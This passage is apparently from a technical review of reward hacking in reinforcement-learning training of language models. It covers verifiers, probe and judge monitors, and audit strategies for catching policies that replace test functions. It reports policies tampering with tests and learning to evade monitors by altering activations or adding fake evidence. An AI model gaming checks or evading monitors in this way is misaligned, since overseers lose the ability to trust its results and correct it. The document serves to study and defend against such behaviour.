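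Here too, an investigator with a second verifier learns more from how disagreement changes over time. Qwen solved 20.6% of problems before training, so if the second verifier is always right, a verifier that accepts a random half of wrong answers starts with pass-side disagreements on about 40% of rollouts. These fall to about 9% by the end of training, when accuracy is 82.2%. A verifier that accepts "Certainly" starts with disagreements only on wrong answers that happen to contain the word. If it ends up accepting everything, as these flawed verifiers usually did, disagreements rise to about 36%, or to 99% if the accepted word is "python". A single measurement at the start could therefore make the random verifier look like the worst of the three, although it is nearly harmless.

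The researchers also tested how often the correct verifier had to replace the faulty one for training to succeed. For the flaws that caused plateaus, using it on one step in ten mostly solved the problem. For "python", training still collapsed at that rate, but using the correct verifier on every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases the trigger remained in the answers. Once the faulty verifier accepted every answer, the policy learned nothing from its steps, so it learned arithmetic from the correct verifier's steps while keeping the trigger. A developer who looked only at final accuracy might think the flaw was gone.

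The main results were similar across three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model. But they all come from one arithmetic task, and the researchers planted triggers much simpler than the flaws in most real verifiers.

### Restating the problem for the second check

A second verifier can be another rule-based check rather than a calculator or a stronger model. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies two such checks to the same output, one of which restates the problem so that memorised labels no longer work.

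Suppose a task lists four parcels, A to D, and labels A and C as going to the northern depot. A and C weigh more than 5 kg, and the other two weigh less. The policy has to state the rule. "Parcels over 5 kg go north" and "A and C go north" both fit the labels, so a checker that only compares the rule's results with the labels accepts both. The second check renames the parcels W, X, Y and Z and changes nothing else. The weight rule still works, but the list of names fails, which produces a pass-side disagreement.

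Checking again with renamed parcels takes little effort and should raise few false alarms, because a real rule doesn't depend on what the parcels are called. Like a hidden test, it can expose hard-coded outputs, but nobody has to write new test cases. However, both checks use the same labels, so if a supplier had wrongly marked a 2 kg parcel as going north, renaming it would preserve the error.

### A coding task where the policy can replace the tests

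Once a second verifier flags a rollout, the developer has to decide what to do with it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares the options on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the submitted program defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one. The policy gets 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles.

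This is tampering by the policy, and the researchers did not prompt or prepare the model to do it. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each setup, with 400 steps and a different data order for each run. Without a monitor, the model learned to tamper in all ten runs. Some of its programs defined a test function that returned immediately, and others printed results without checking them.

The researchers could identify every successful hack by running the original tests separately. The monitors did not get those results, as would be the case if nobody had noticed the flaw. A developer who knew about the loophole should run the original tests too, or close the loophole. Comparing results from the two sets of tests would also miss a program that replaced the tests but still solved the problem, since it passes both.

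One monitor was an AI judge that read the code. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read the policy's internal activations. The researchers trained the probe on examples of deception and similar behaviour from other tasks. The table shows how the monitors performed on hacked and honest programs before anyone trained a policy against them.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest programs flagged | Difference |
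|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 |
| Probe, threshold set for 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Probe, threshold set for 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% | 0.63 |
| Judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% | 0.73 |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.82 |

The probe's thresholds transferred badly. The threshold chosen to flag 10% of honest examples in the probe's validation data flagged almost 40% of honest programs here. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on rollouts from the actual training task, even if the monitor has a published false-alarm rate.

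### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

A penalty subtracts points from a flagged rollout. Discarding it, which the researchers call screening, leaves it out of the group's advantage calculation, so the policy learns nothing from its reward. The difference shows up in a group of four programs with no correct solution. Suppose two fail honestly and two replace the tests, and the monitor catches one of the two hacks. These are the resulting advantages:

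| Program | No monitor | 3-point penalty | 6-point penalty | Discarding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Honest failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Hack, caught | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | none |
| Hack, missed | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |

With a 3-point penalty, the missed hack gains more than the caught one loses, so training still encourages hacking. Discarding the caught hack discourages hacking even less, because that hack then gets no negative advantage. With a 6-point penalty, the missed hack's gain equals the caught one's loss.

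The same reasoning shows how good a monitor has to be. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests and w the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for passing. Let J be the share of hacks flagged minus the share of honest programs flagged, which is the last column of the monitor table and the same J as for verifiers. A successful hack then earns less than an honest attempt, on average, only if

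$$wJ > 1 - q$$

In one case from the study, the monitor is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest programs, the penalty is 3 points, and the honest success rate is about 35%. Hacking then earns 0.8 points on average and honest work about 1.25. Honest work earns more because wJ, at 0.8, exceeds 1 − q, at 0.65.

At the start of training, the model solved only 20% of these problems, so J had to exceed 0.8 for the 3-point penalty to work. In the table, only Kimi K2.5 exceeds that value. Halving the penalty would require a J of 1.6, but J can't exceed 1. This fits the experiments, where low penalties failed to stop the hacking. The rule also suggests that easier problems help a monitor. On an easier set, where the model initially solved 49%, a J of just over 0.5 would be enough. Runs on easier problems did hack less often, with or without a monitor. Without one, 60% of runs on the easier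 set learned to hack, compared with all runs on the hard set.

The inequality describes only the starting incentives, and a higher penalty can also harm training. When the researchers made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect programs. In those runs, the policy gained more reward by changing its activations to lower the probe's score than by solving problems.

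Discarding flagged programs avoided that shift in the policy's activations. It didn't reliably stop the hacking, because the policy was still rewarded for hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With language-model judges, discarding didn't help. The study therefore recommends discarding flagged programs when the monitor is a probe, and using a more capable judge when the monitor is a language model.

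False alarms also do less harm when the developer discards flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them. In a second environment, where the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the best probe setup flagged 48.1% of honest answers. A penalty would have punished all of those answers. Discarding flagged answers and using easier questions still reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a run without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2%. But discarding too many rollouts can leave groups with no useful comparison, which effectively makes each training step smaller.

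### When the second verifier becomes a target

Once a second verifier's verdict leads to penalties or discarded rollouts, training favours outputs that evade it, as with Qwen's behaviour monitor. In the LeetCode runs, the policy trained against the judge added explanations after its code and printed labelled test results that looked like evidence. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge. The researchers also simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, so their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. These simulated monitors did at least as well as real ones of equal or greater accuracy.

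With the probe, the policy first wrote hacks that the probe had always been bad at recognising. Its internal activations later changed so that the probe gave hacks lower scores. The policy learned to evade the probe from the penalty alone, without ever seeing how the probe worked. By the end of training, the hacks alone would not have shown which kind of evasion came first.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also tested whether a judge kept out of training would still catch the hacks. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen judge that set the penalty fell by 43%. On the same rollouts, the accuracy of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a second judge out of the reward is still sensible, but it protects much less than its separation from training suggests. The shared mistakes that made nine judges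 worth about two votes may also explain why these three judges lost accuracy.

The judges' accuracy before training didn't show which ones would be more robust. In the table, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B have nearly the same accuracy before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped the Qwen model but hurt GLM 5.1.

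A more specialised probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs, stopped the hacking. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the probe in place, the policy's activations did not shift to avoid it. In seven new runs the activations did shift, by about as much as with the original probe, even though the hacking stayed suppressed. The policy can therefore learn to avoid a monitor before any visible hack gets through.

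### Why keep the reasoning out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a policy may reveal there that it plans to replace the tests. If a grader reads that reasoning and penalises what it finds, the policy can learn to hack without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues (2025) observed this when they applied training pressure to a model's reasoning, a result cited by Arunkumar and colleagues and by the LeetCode study. A developer who withholds the reasoning from any verifier that affects the reward can still use it to investigate suspicious rollouts. Withholding it also avoids biasing the grader, as noted earlier.

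Withholding it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays honest. The LeetCode study cites later work suggesting that penalties based only on the final output can also make a model's reasoning less revealing. Its own experiments can't test this, because the researchers switched off the policy's reasoning.

### Planted flaws and malicious suppliers

In these experiments, the researchers either planted the flaw themselves or built a loophole they already understood. None of them measured how often disagreement exposed a verifier that an attacker had secretly corrupted. The related studies that Arunkumar and colleagues describe inject errors or audit existing verifiers, so they also leave that question open.

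Their missing-rule verifier is the closest to what a supplier might do. Deleting one of the eight rules they tested changed between 2.29% and 10.11% of all access decisions, depending on the rule. A developer with a trusted copy of the rules could find such a change before training by comparing decisions on every request. Without that copy, the developer might get little warning during training, since the models in those runs ended up about as good as the ones trained on the exact reward. An attacker could also target a few specific requests, and even serious harm there would barely change the average.

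A direct test would need two teams. One would corrupt the answer keys or test files in some training runs and leave the rest alone. The other would have to identify the corrupted runs from the verifiers' disagreements, without being told which runs were corrupted or how. The clean runs are needed to count false alarms.

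## What several verifiers per rollout cost, and how to spend a limited budget

In many of the experiments with planted flaws, the second verifier could score every rollout because it was a calculator or a short program. Running a software project's full test suite or a large AI judge on every rollout can cost much more. Suppose a batch has N rollouts, the first verifier costs c₁ per rollout and the second costs c₂, and the developer sends a share f of the rollouts to the second. Checking the batch then costs

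$$N(c_1 + f\,c_2)$$

When c₂ is much larger than c₁, the total cost depends mostly on f. The choice of rollouts also determines which disagreements the developer can see.

### Money, accelerator time and delay

The value of c₂ depends on what is scarce. A judge called through a commercial service costs money. A judge on the developer's own hardware takes up accelerator chips that could otherwise generate rollouts or update the policy. Unit tests mostly run on ordinary processors, but they can delay the training step, because the update can't start until every reward has arrived.

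Delay doesn't follow the formula exactly. Suppose a test suite takes 30 seconds and 16 machines run suites in parallel. A batch of 256 rollouts then needs 16 rounds, or eight minutes. If one program hangs until a five-minute time limit, the whole batch may have to wait for it. A second verifier that doesn't affect the reward can run later, so it costs the same but causes no delay.

Published studies rarely give the price of a single test run or judge call. Most of the available figures are percentages of training time, such as the 6% and 25.7% that the two mathematics cascades added.

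Checking the work of coding agents takes more infrastructure. Together AI describes a training set of about 4,500 problems, each with its own Docker image (a packaged copy of the software it needs). Computing the reward requires running the project's test suite on each rollout. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) calls such test environments heavy and fragile, and proposes replacing them with a model that judges patches by reasoning. The model's reported accuracy is 72.2%, so a developer who used it to avoid running tests would have to accept some wrong verdicts.

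Cheap repairs to the first verifier should come before adding a second, because a repair is paid for once and a second verifier adds a cost to every batch. Gupta and Joshi report that Rajan's repair of 9 hackable coding tasks cost $3.60, or about 40 cents each. They also report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's experiment would remove about half of the false positives.

Generating more rollouts is a poor substitute for better checking. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with deliberate errors in the reward. The errors lowered accuracy, and using many more rollouts per prompt didn't close the gap.

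### Checking everything, the acceptances or the rejections

In the earlier example with 10,000 rollouts, the rule checker accepted 4,400 and rejected 5,600. Suppose a judge call costs 50 times as much as a rule check (an invented ratio).

| Rollouts sent to the judge | f | Cost, in rule checks | Tampered rollouts exposed | Rejected correct answers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1.00 | 510,000 | 90 | 665 |
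| Accepted by the rules | 0.44 | 230,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Rejected by the rules | 0.56 | 290,000 | 0 | 665 |

Checking only the acceptances exposes the same 90 tampered rollouts for less than half the cost. Checks on the rejections alone miss all 90, but they find correct answers that were wrongly rejected, which is the purpose of the cascades used in mathematics.

Some tampering, such as the failed attempts to alter the test harness in Qwen's rollouts, shows up only among the rejected rollouts. An altered answer key can also leave no accepted rollouts to check. If a supplier changes the answer to the marbles problem to 2/5, which none of the four rollouts gave, the rule checker rejects all four.

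As the policy improves during training, checking every acceptance takes more work and checking every rejection takes less. If the policy goes from solving 20% of problems to solving 80%, the number of acceptances roughly quadruples and the number of rejections falls by more than half. A budget set at the start for checking every acceptance would soon be too small.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend reading alarms. Checking all the acceptances produces 305 disagreements, which would take about 25 hours to read at five minutes each. A developer who only wants to know whether any tampering is happening could check a random 5% of the acceptances instead. This takes about 220 judge calls and produces about 15 disagreements, with a 99% chance that at least one of them is a tampered rollout. Training the policy to stop tampering takes more checks.

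### Audit the groups with the fewest passes first

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of expensive checks during GRPO training. A weak verifier scores every rollout, giving a reward of *a* to those it accepts, a smaller reward of *b* to well-formed rollouts it rejects, and 0 to malformed ones. A strong verifier checks only rollouts that the weak verifier accepted, and those that fail count as hacks.

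The developer sets the budget as a share of the batch's weak passes. The method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. Suppose four groups have 1, 3, 8 and 12 passes and the budget is a third of the total, or 8 checks. Auditing the first two groups takes 4 checks. The third group would take 8 but only 4 remain, so the method audits it with a probability of one half, which brings the average total to 8 checks.

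The reason for starting with the fewest passes is that GRPO rewards a rollout most when few others in its group succeed. In a group of K rollouts of which k pass, and the rest all receive b, the advantage of an uncaught hack is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, each passing rollout has an advantage of 3.75 if only one passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. (These values are slightly lower than in the earlier examples because they use the sample standard deviation.) Eight hacks in one group have a larger total advantage than a single hack, but finding them takes eight checks, so each check corrects only about a quarter as much advantage as catching the single hack would.

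Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks for a given expected number of checks. The proof compares only methods that choose whole groups by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. It also assumes that a check is worth no more in groups with more passes, which could fail if hacks are concentrated in those groups. If the passes in each group are either all hacks or all correct, hacks would have to be almost four times as common in groups with eight passes as in groups with one for a check to be worth more in the groups with eight.

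### Why withdrawing the reward isn't enough

Li and colleagues give a caught hack a reward of 2b − a, rather than b, the reward for an ordinary failure. This "reflected penalty", as they call it, is as far below b as a is above it. In their LeetCode experiment, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so a caught hack receives −2.5. The table shows the advantages in a group with four hacks, twelve failures and no correct solutions.

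| Rollout | No audit | Reward withdrawn | Reflected penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of the 4 hacks | +1.68 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Each of the 12 failures | −0.56 | 0 | +0.56 |

Withdrawing the reward, which is the 3-point penalty in the previous section, gives all 16 rollouts the same score. The policy then learns nothing from the group, but hacks in the unaudited groups still earn positive advantages. The reflected penalty, which is the 6-point one, pushes the policy away from hacking as strongly as the original reward pushed it towards hacking. This can offset some of the hacks that the audits miss.

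Withdrawing the reward from caught hacks works better when the group also contains correct solutions. If four of the twelve failures had been correct, each correct program would get an advantage of +1.68 and each caught hack −0.56. Withdrawing the reward is therefore least useful on hard problems, which the policy rarely solves correctly.

As a side effect, the reflected penalty gives honest failures a positive advantage in an all-hack group. These failures are better than tampering, but they are still wrong answers.

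### What happened in training

Li and colleagues first used the LeetCode task from the previous section, in which a program can replace the function that tests it. The strong verifier was the problem's real test suite. They started from a Qwen3-4B policy that already hacked in 24.2% of its rollouts and trained it for 40 more steps. The budget allowed strong checks on 33% of the weak passes, and caught hacks received the reflected penalty.

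| Audit method | Hack rate, last ten steps | Strong checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (one run) | 53.4% | 0 |
| Random single passes | 45.6% to 55.8% | about 2,650 on average |
| Random groups | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0% to 0.16% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

Each audit method had three runs. Hacking fell close to zero within about ten steps when audits started with the groups that had the fewest passes, but it spread when groups were audited at random. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of the random ones. The targeted audits then needed fewer checks because the budget is a share of the passes, and passes fell as hacking disappeared.

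Each run generated 10,240 rollouts, so f was about 0.13 for this method, compared with about 0.5 in a single run that audited every pass. With the 30-second test suite and 16 machines from the earlier example, this method would shorten the average delay per step from about four and a half minutes to one and a half. But the strong checks can't start until the weak verifier has scored the whole batch, because the method has to rank the groups first.

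The policy tampered more often than the hack rates indicate. With random group audits, 84% to 95% of programs in the last ten steps defined their own test function, including many that also solved the problem. With the fewest-passes method, less than 0.4% did. Programming skill didn't improve, however, and accuracy on new problems was about the same under both methods.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but only withdrew the reward for caught hacks, the late hack rate was 46.4%, no better than with eight random groups. The reflected penalty reduced it to 0.04%. When they audited every pass but still only withdrew the reward, late hack rates in three runs were 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%. Full audits with the reflected penalty eliminated hacking in all three.

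Earlier work on a different kind of reward also favours targeted checks. Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy's own majority vote supplied the reward, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems kept training from collapsing if the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not if they chose them at random.

### How small the budget can be

On the LeetCode task, a budget of 20% of the passes stopped the hacking in both runs, but 10% left late hack rates of 40% and 45% because the corrected groups couldn't outweigh the hacks that still earned rewards in other groups.

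Increasing the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 didn't solve this. At a 10% budget, hacking dropped to about 2% midway through the run, then rose to 10% by the end and to 45% after training continued. Multiplying the whole change in an audited group's advantages by 3.1 did work at the same budget, although the evidence is a single run.

Starting audits late also makes hacking harder to stop. In a pilot that began 40 steps further into the unaudited run, late hacking was still 31% with a 20% budget. A developer who notices tampering early may therefore need fewer checks to stop it.

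Li and colleagues could often predict whether an audit budget would be enough to stop hacking. Before training, they sampled rollouts for about 1,000 prompts and calculated the total advantage that hacks would keep after the planned audits. They predicted that hacking would stop if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. These predictions were correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded them in advance. They did not compare this method with a simpler forecast.

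The total was less useful for choosing between methods. A more elaborate method that audited parts of groups produced a more negative total but left late hacking at 48%, compared with 31% for the simpler method. Penalising only some of the similar hacks in a group adds noise to the update, which may explain the higher rate, but the researchers could not establish this.

### Why unbiased corrections lost accuracy

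Random audits can work if the correction for each caught hack is large enough to make up for the hacks that the audits missed. Inverse-propensity weighting does this by dividing the correction by the hack's chance of being audited. Li and colleagues tested this method on Countdown-Code, where the policy must reach a target number using given numbers and can cheat by rewriting the target. The strong verifier checks the answer against the original numbers and target.

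Here a is 1.2 and b is 0.2, so the reflected penalty is −0.8. With a 28% chance of an audit, a caught hack receives

$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} \approx -5.94$$

The average reward over all possible audits is then −0.8, the same as if the strong verifier had checked everything, so the correction is unbiased.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation undoes this. Suppose a group of eight has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. The −5.94 raises the standard deviation so much that the caught hack's advantage is only −2.42. The three uncaught hacks still get +0.59 each, more than the failures' +0.17. In one run with this division, the hacking rate late in training was 19%, versus under 1% without it.

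A second unbiased correction comes from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's 2026 blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method audits randomly chosen whole groups and adjusts the advantages after the division. If a group had a one-in-four chance of being audited, the method multiplies the change in each advantage by four.

The next table compares single Countdown-Code runs with the same random seed, all using the reflected penalty. The last column gives accuracy on new problems relative to the fewest-passes method.

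| Audit method | Late hack rate | Strong checks | Accuracy difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08% | 1,403 | baseline |
| Random groups, no weighting | 50.12% | 2,368 | −5.3 points |
| Random single passes, weighted | 0.82% | 1,341 | −6.1 points |
| Random groups, Sakib's correction | 2.19% | 1,429 | −8.0 points |
| Sakib's correction, more audits of groups with few passes | 0.27% | 1,498 | −1.2 points |
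| Every pass | 0.12% | 5,089 | +2.1 points |

Across three seeds, the weighted single-pass method lost 6.1 to 11.8 points and Sakib's correction lost 8.0 to 11.5. The fewest-passes method stayed within about two points of a full audit while using 28% as many checks.

Sakib's correction has the same average update as a full audit on any given batch, so its loss of accuracy must come from randomness, because a few audited groups receive very large corrections while most groups receive none. The one run that audited groups with few passes more often than other groups recovered most of the loss. The loss may also be specific to the task, since Sakib's correction did about as well on LeetCode as the fewest-passes method.

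Half of the checks in the fewest-passes method may be unnecessary. A version that chose groups using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have, got the same result with 648 checks instead of 1,403. Training only on the audited groups also stopped the hacking, but the policy's responses became so long that 34% of its answers to new problems were missing, nearly all because the responses hit the length limit.

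### Checks for training and checks for measurement

Sakib and colleagues trained no policy and instead wanted to estimate what a full audit of a fixed set of attempts at software tasks would have shown. They favoured groups with more passes, which they found reduced the variance of the estimate. Li and colleagues' own variance calculation supported favouring groups with fewer passes, so the best allocation for estimation may depend on the data and on what is being estimated.

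The fewest-passes method gives a misleading estimate of how common hacking is among all passes. In one LeetCode run, the estimate would have been too high, because 62.5% of the method's early checks found a hack, compared with 45.9% for random groups at a similar stage.

Tax authorities face the same conflict when they choose whom to audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of audit selection for the US Internal Revenue Service, found that always choosing the most promising cases biased estimates for the whole population, while methods that kept some random selection gave unbiased estimates with little loss of revenue. A developer could similarly set aside part of the budget for random checks and calculate the hack rate from those alone.

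### If the strong verifier is wrong

Li and colleagues assume that the strong verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. Both assumptions were reasonable in their two environments, where the strong verifier also took little enough compute to run on every rollout. They have not tested a strong verifier that is error-prone or needs a lot of compute.

The strong verifier's errors would do the most damage in groups with few passes, which are checked first under this method. If the only pass in a group of 16 is a correct solution to a hard problem and the strong verifier wrongly rejects it, the reflected penalty changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. With extra tests like Zhang's, where only about half of the failures were real errors, the penalty would hit correct programs about as often as wrong ones. A judge without reference answers could be even worse on hard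 problems. Until a developer has measured the strong verifier's errors on groups with few passes, withdrawing the reward is safer than reflecting it.

As with the monitors in the previous section, a policy could also learn to exploit the strong verifier's blind spots.

The method also assumes that the weak verifier passes every rollout the strong one would accept. Rule-based checkers in mathematics break this assumption whenever they reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. Those answers never reach the strong verifier, so the method can't restore their reward.

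An altered answer key breaks the assumption too. If the key for the marbles problem lists 2/3, one rollout in four passes, and the method would audit that group early. A strong verifier with the right answer would mark 2/3 wrong and reverse its advantage. But the correct answers 1/3 and 12/36 would get the same positive advantage as the wrong answer 1/2, so the policy would learn to avoid 2/3 without learning which answer is correct. Li and colleagues studied only hacks by the policy, not sabotage by a supplier.

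Their experiments also used small policies, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The policies trained for only 40 steps after hacking had already begun, so the hacking could return in longer runs.

### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues proved that a verifier's own record can't guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct answers. They then developed another way to use audits, called projected audit correction, which leaves the reward unchanged and adds a second term to the policy's update.

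Let g be the direction in which changing the policy's weights raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Subtracting h from the update would reduce hacking, but it could also reduce correct answers. The method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g and subtracts the rest:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

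λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the policy has only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). For a small step, ordinary training raises the acceptance rate by 1 unit, made up of 0.6 units of hacks and 0.4 of correct answers. The correction is (0, −0.8λ). With λ = 1, acceptance still rises by 1 unit, but hacks fall by 0.04 and correct answers rise by 1.04. Because the acceptance rate grows at the same speed, any reduction in hacks has to be matched by more correct answers.

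This works only if λ is large enough. In the example, hacks still increase when λ is below about 0.94. The balance between hacks and correct answers also depends on the verifier accepting every correct answer. If it rejects some, the correction could make those answers rarer, and the acceptance rate would not show the loss.

The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack, but the method can work when they cover only some. Moya and colleagues tested it on the digit-replacement task described earlier, where ordinary GRPO training ended with 2.2% of answers correct. Auditing every accepted response raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

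It did much worse on Countdown-Code. The original version made the policy collapse within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimiser. In the adapted version, late hacking reached 64.8%. Removing the projection lowered it to 15.2%, still far above the rate with the fewest-passes method. They point out that the reward continues to reinforce hacks at every step, and the correction has to overcome this. They ran each version only once, and Moya and colleagues' guarantees don't cover the adaptation. Still, the result on the digit task isn't enough reason to expect the method to work elsewhere.

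### Estimating false negatives from a sample of rejections

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a small AI verifier to recheck a random share of the answers that a rule checker rejects during training. Gupta and Joshi put that share at about 10%. The rechecks are meant to estimate how often the rule checker rejects correct answers, so that the training can be corrected for it.

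If the rule checker accepts P rollouts and the AI verifier accepts F of the sampled rejections, with a sampled share q, the estimate is

$$\text{false-negative rate} \approx \frac{F/q}{F/q + P}$$

In the example with 10,000 rollouts, checking a 10% sample of the rejections takes 560 judge calls instead of 5,600. The judge would accept about 91 of them, which scales up to 910 false negatives across all the rejections. With 4,400 acceptances, the estimated false-negative rate is 910 / (910 + 4,400), or 17.1%. The true rate is 14%. The estimate is too high mainly because about a quarter of the answers the judge accepted were wrong.

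A batch of 256 rollouts would contain only about 14 sampled rejections, and the judge would accept two or three of them. So Cai and colleagues average the estimate over recent steps.

The false-negative rate m then sets the size of each update. An accepted rollout gets a weight of m and a rejected one gets −(1 − m). If m is 0.14, these are +0.14 and −0.86. The checker accepts 86% of correct rollouts and rejects 14%, so their average weight is

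$$0.86 \times 0.14 - 0.14 \times 0.86 = 0$$

A wrong rollout that the checker always rejects gets −0.86. The policy therefore learns by making wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. On average, the checker's false rejections don't push the policy away from correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised a benchmark score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers made the checker reject certain answer formats. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. The correction assumes every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected. It failed in another study where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

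The estimate can't reveal a hack that the rule checker accepts, because it treats every acceptance as correct. A sudden rise in the estimate could still mean that someone has changed the checker's settings. If the small verifier works without the answer keys, a rise could also mean that someone has altered many of the keys.
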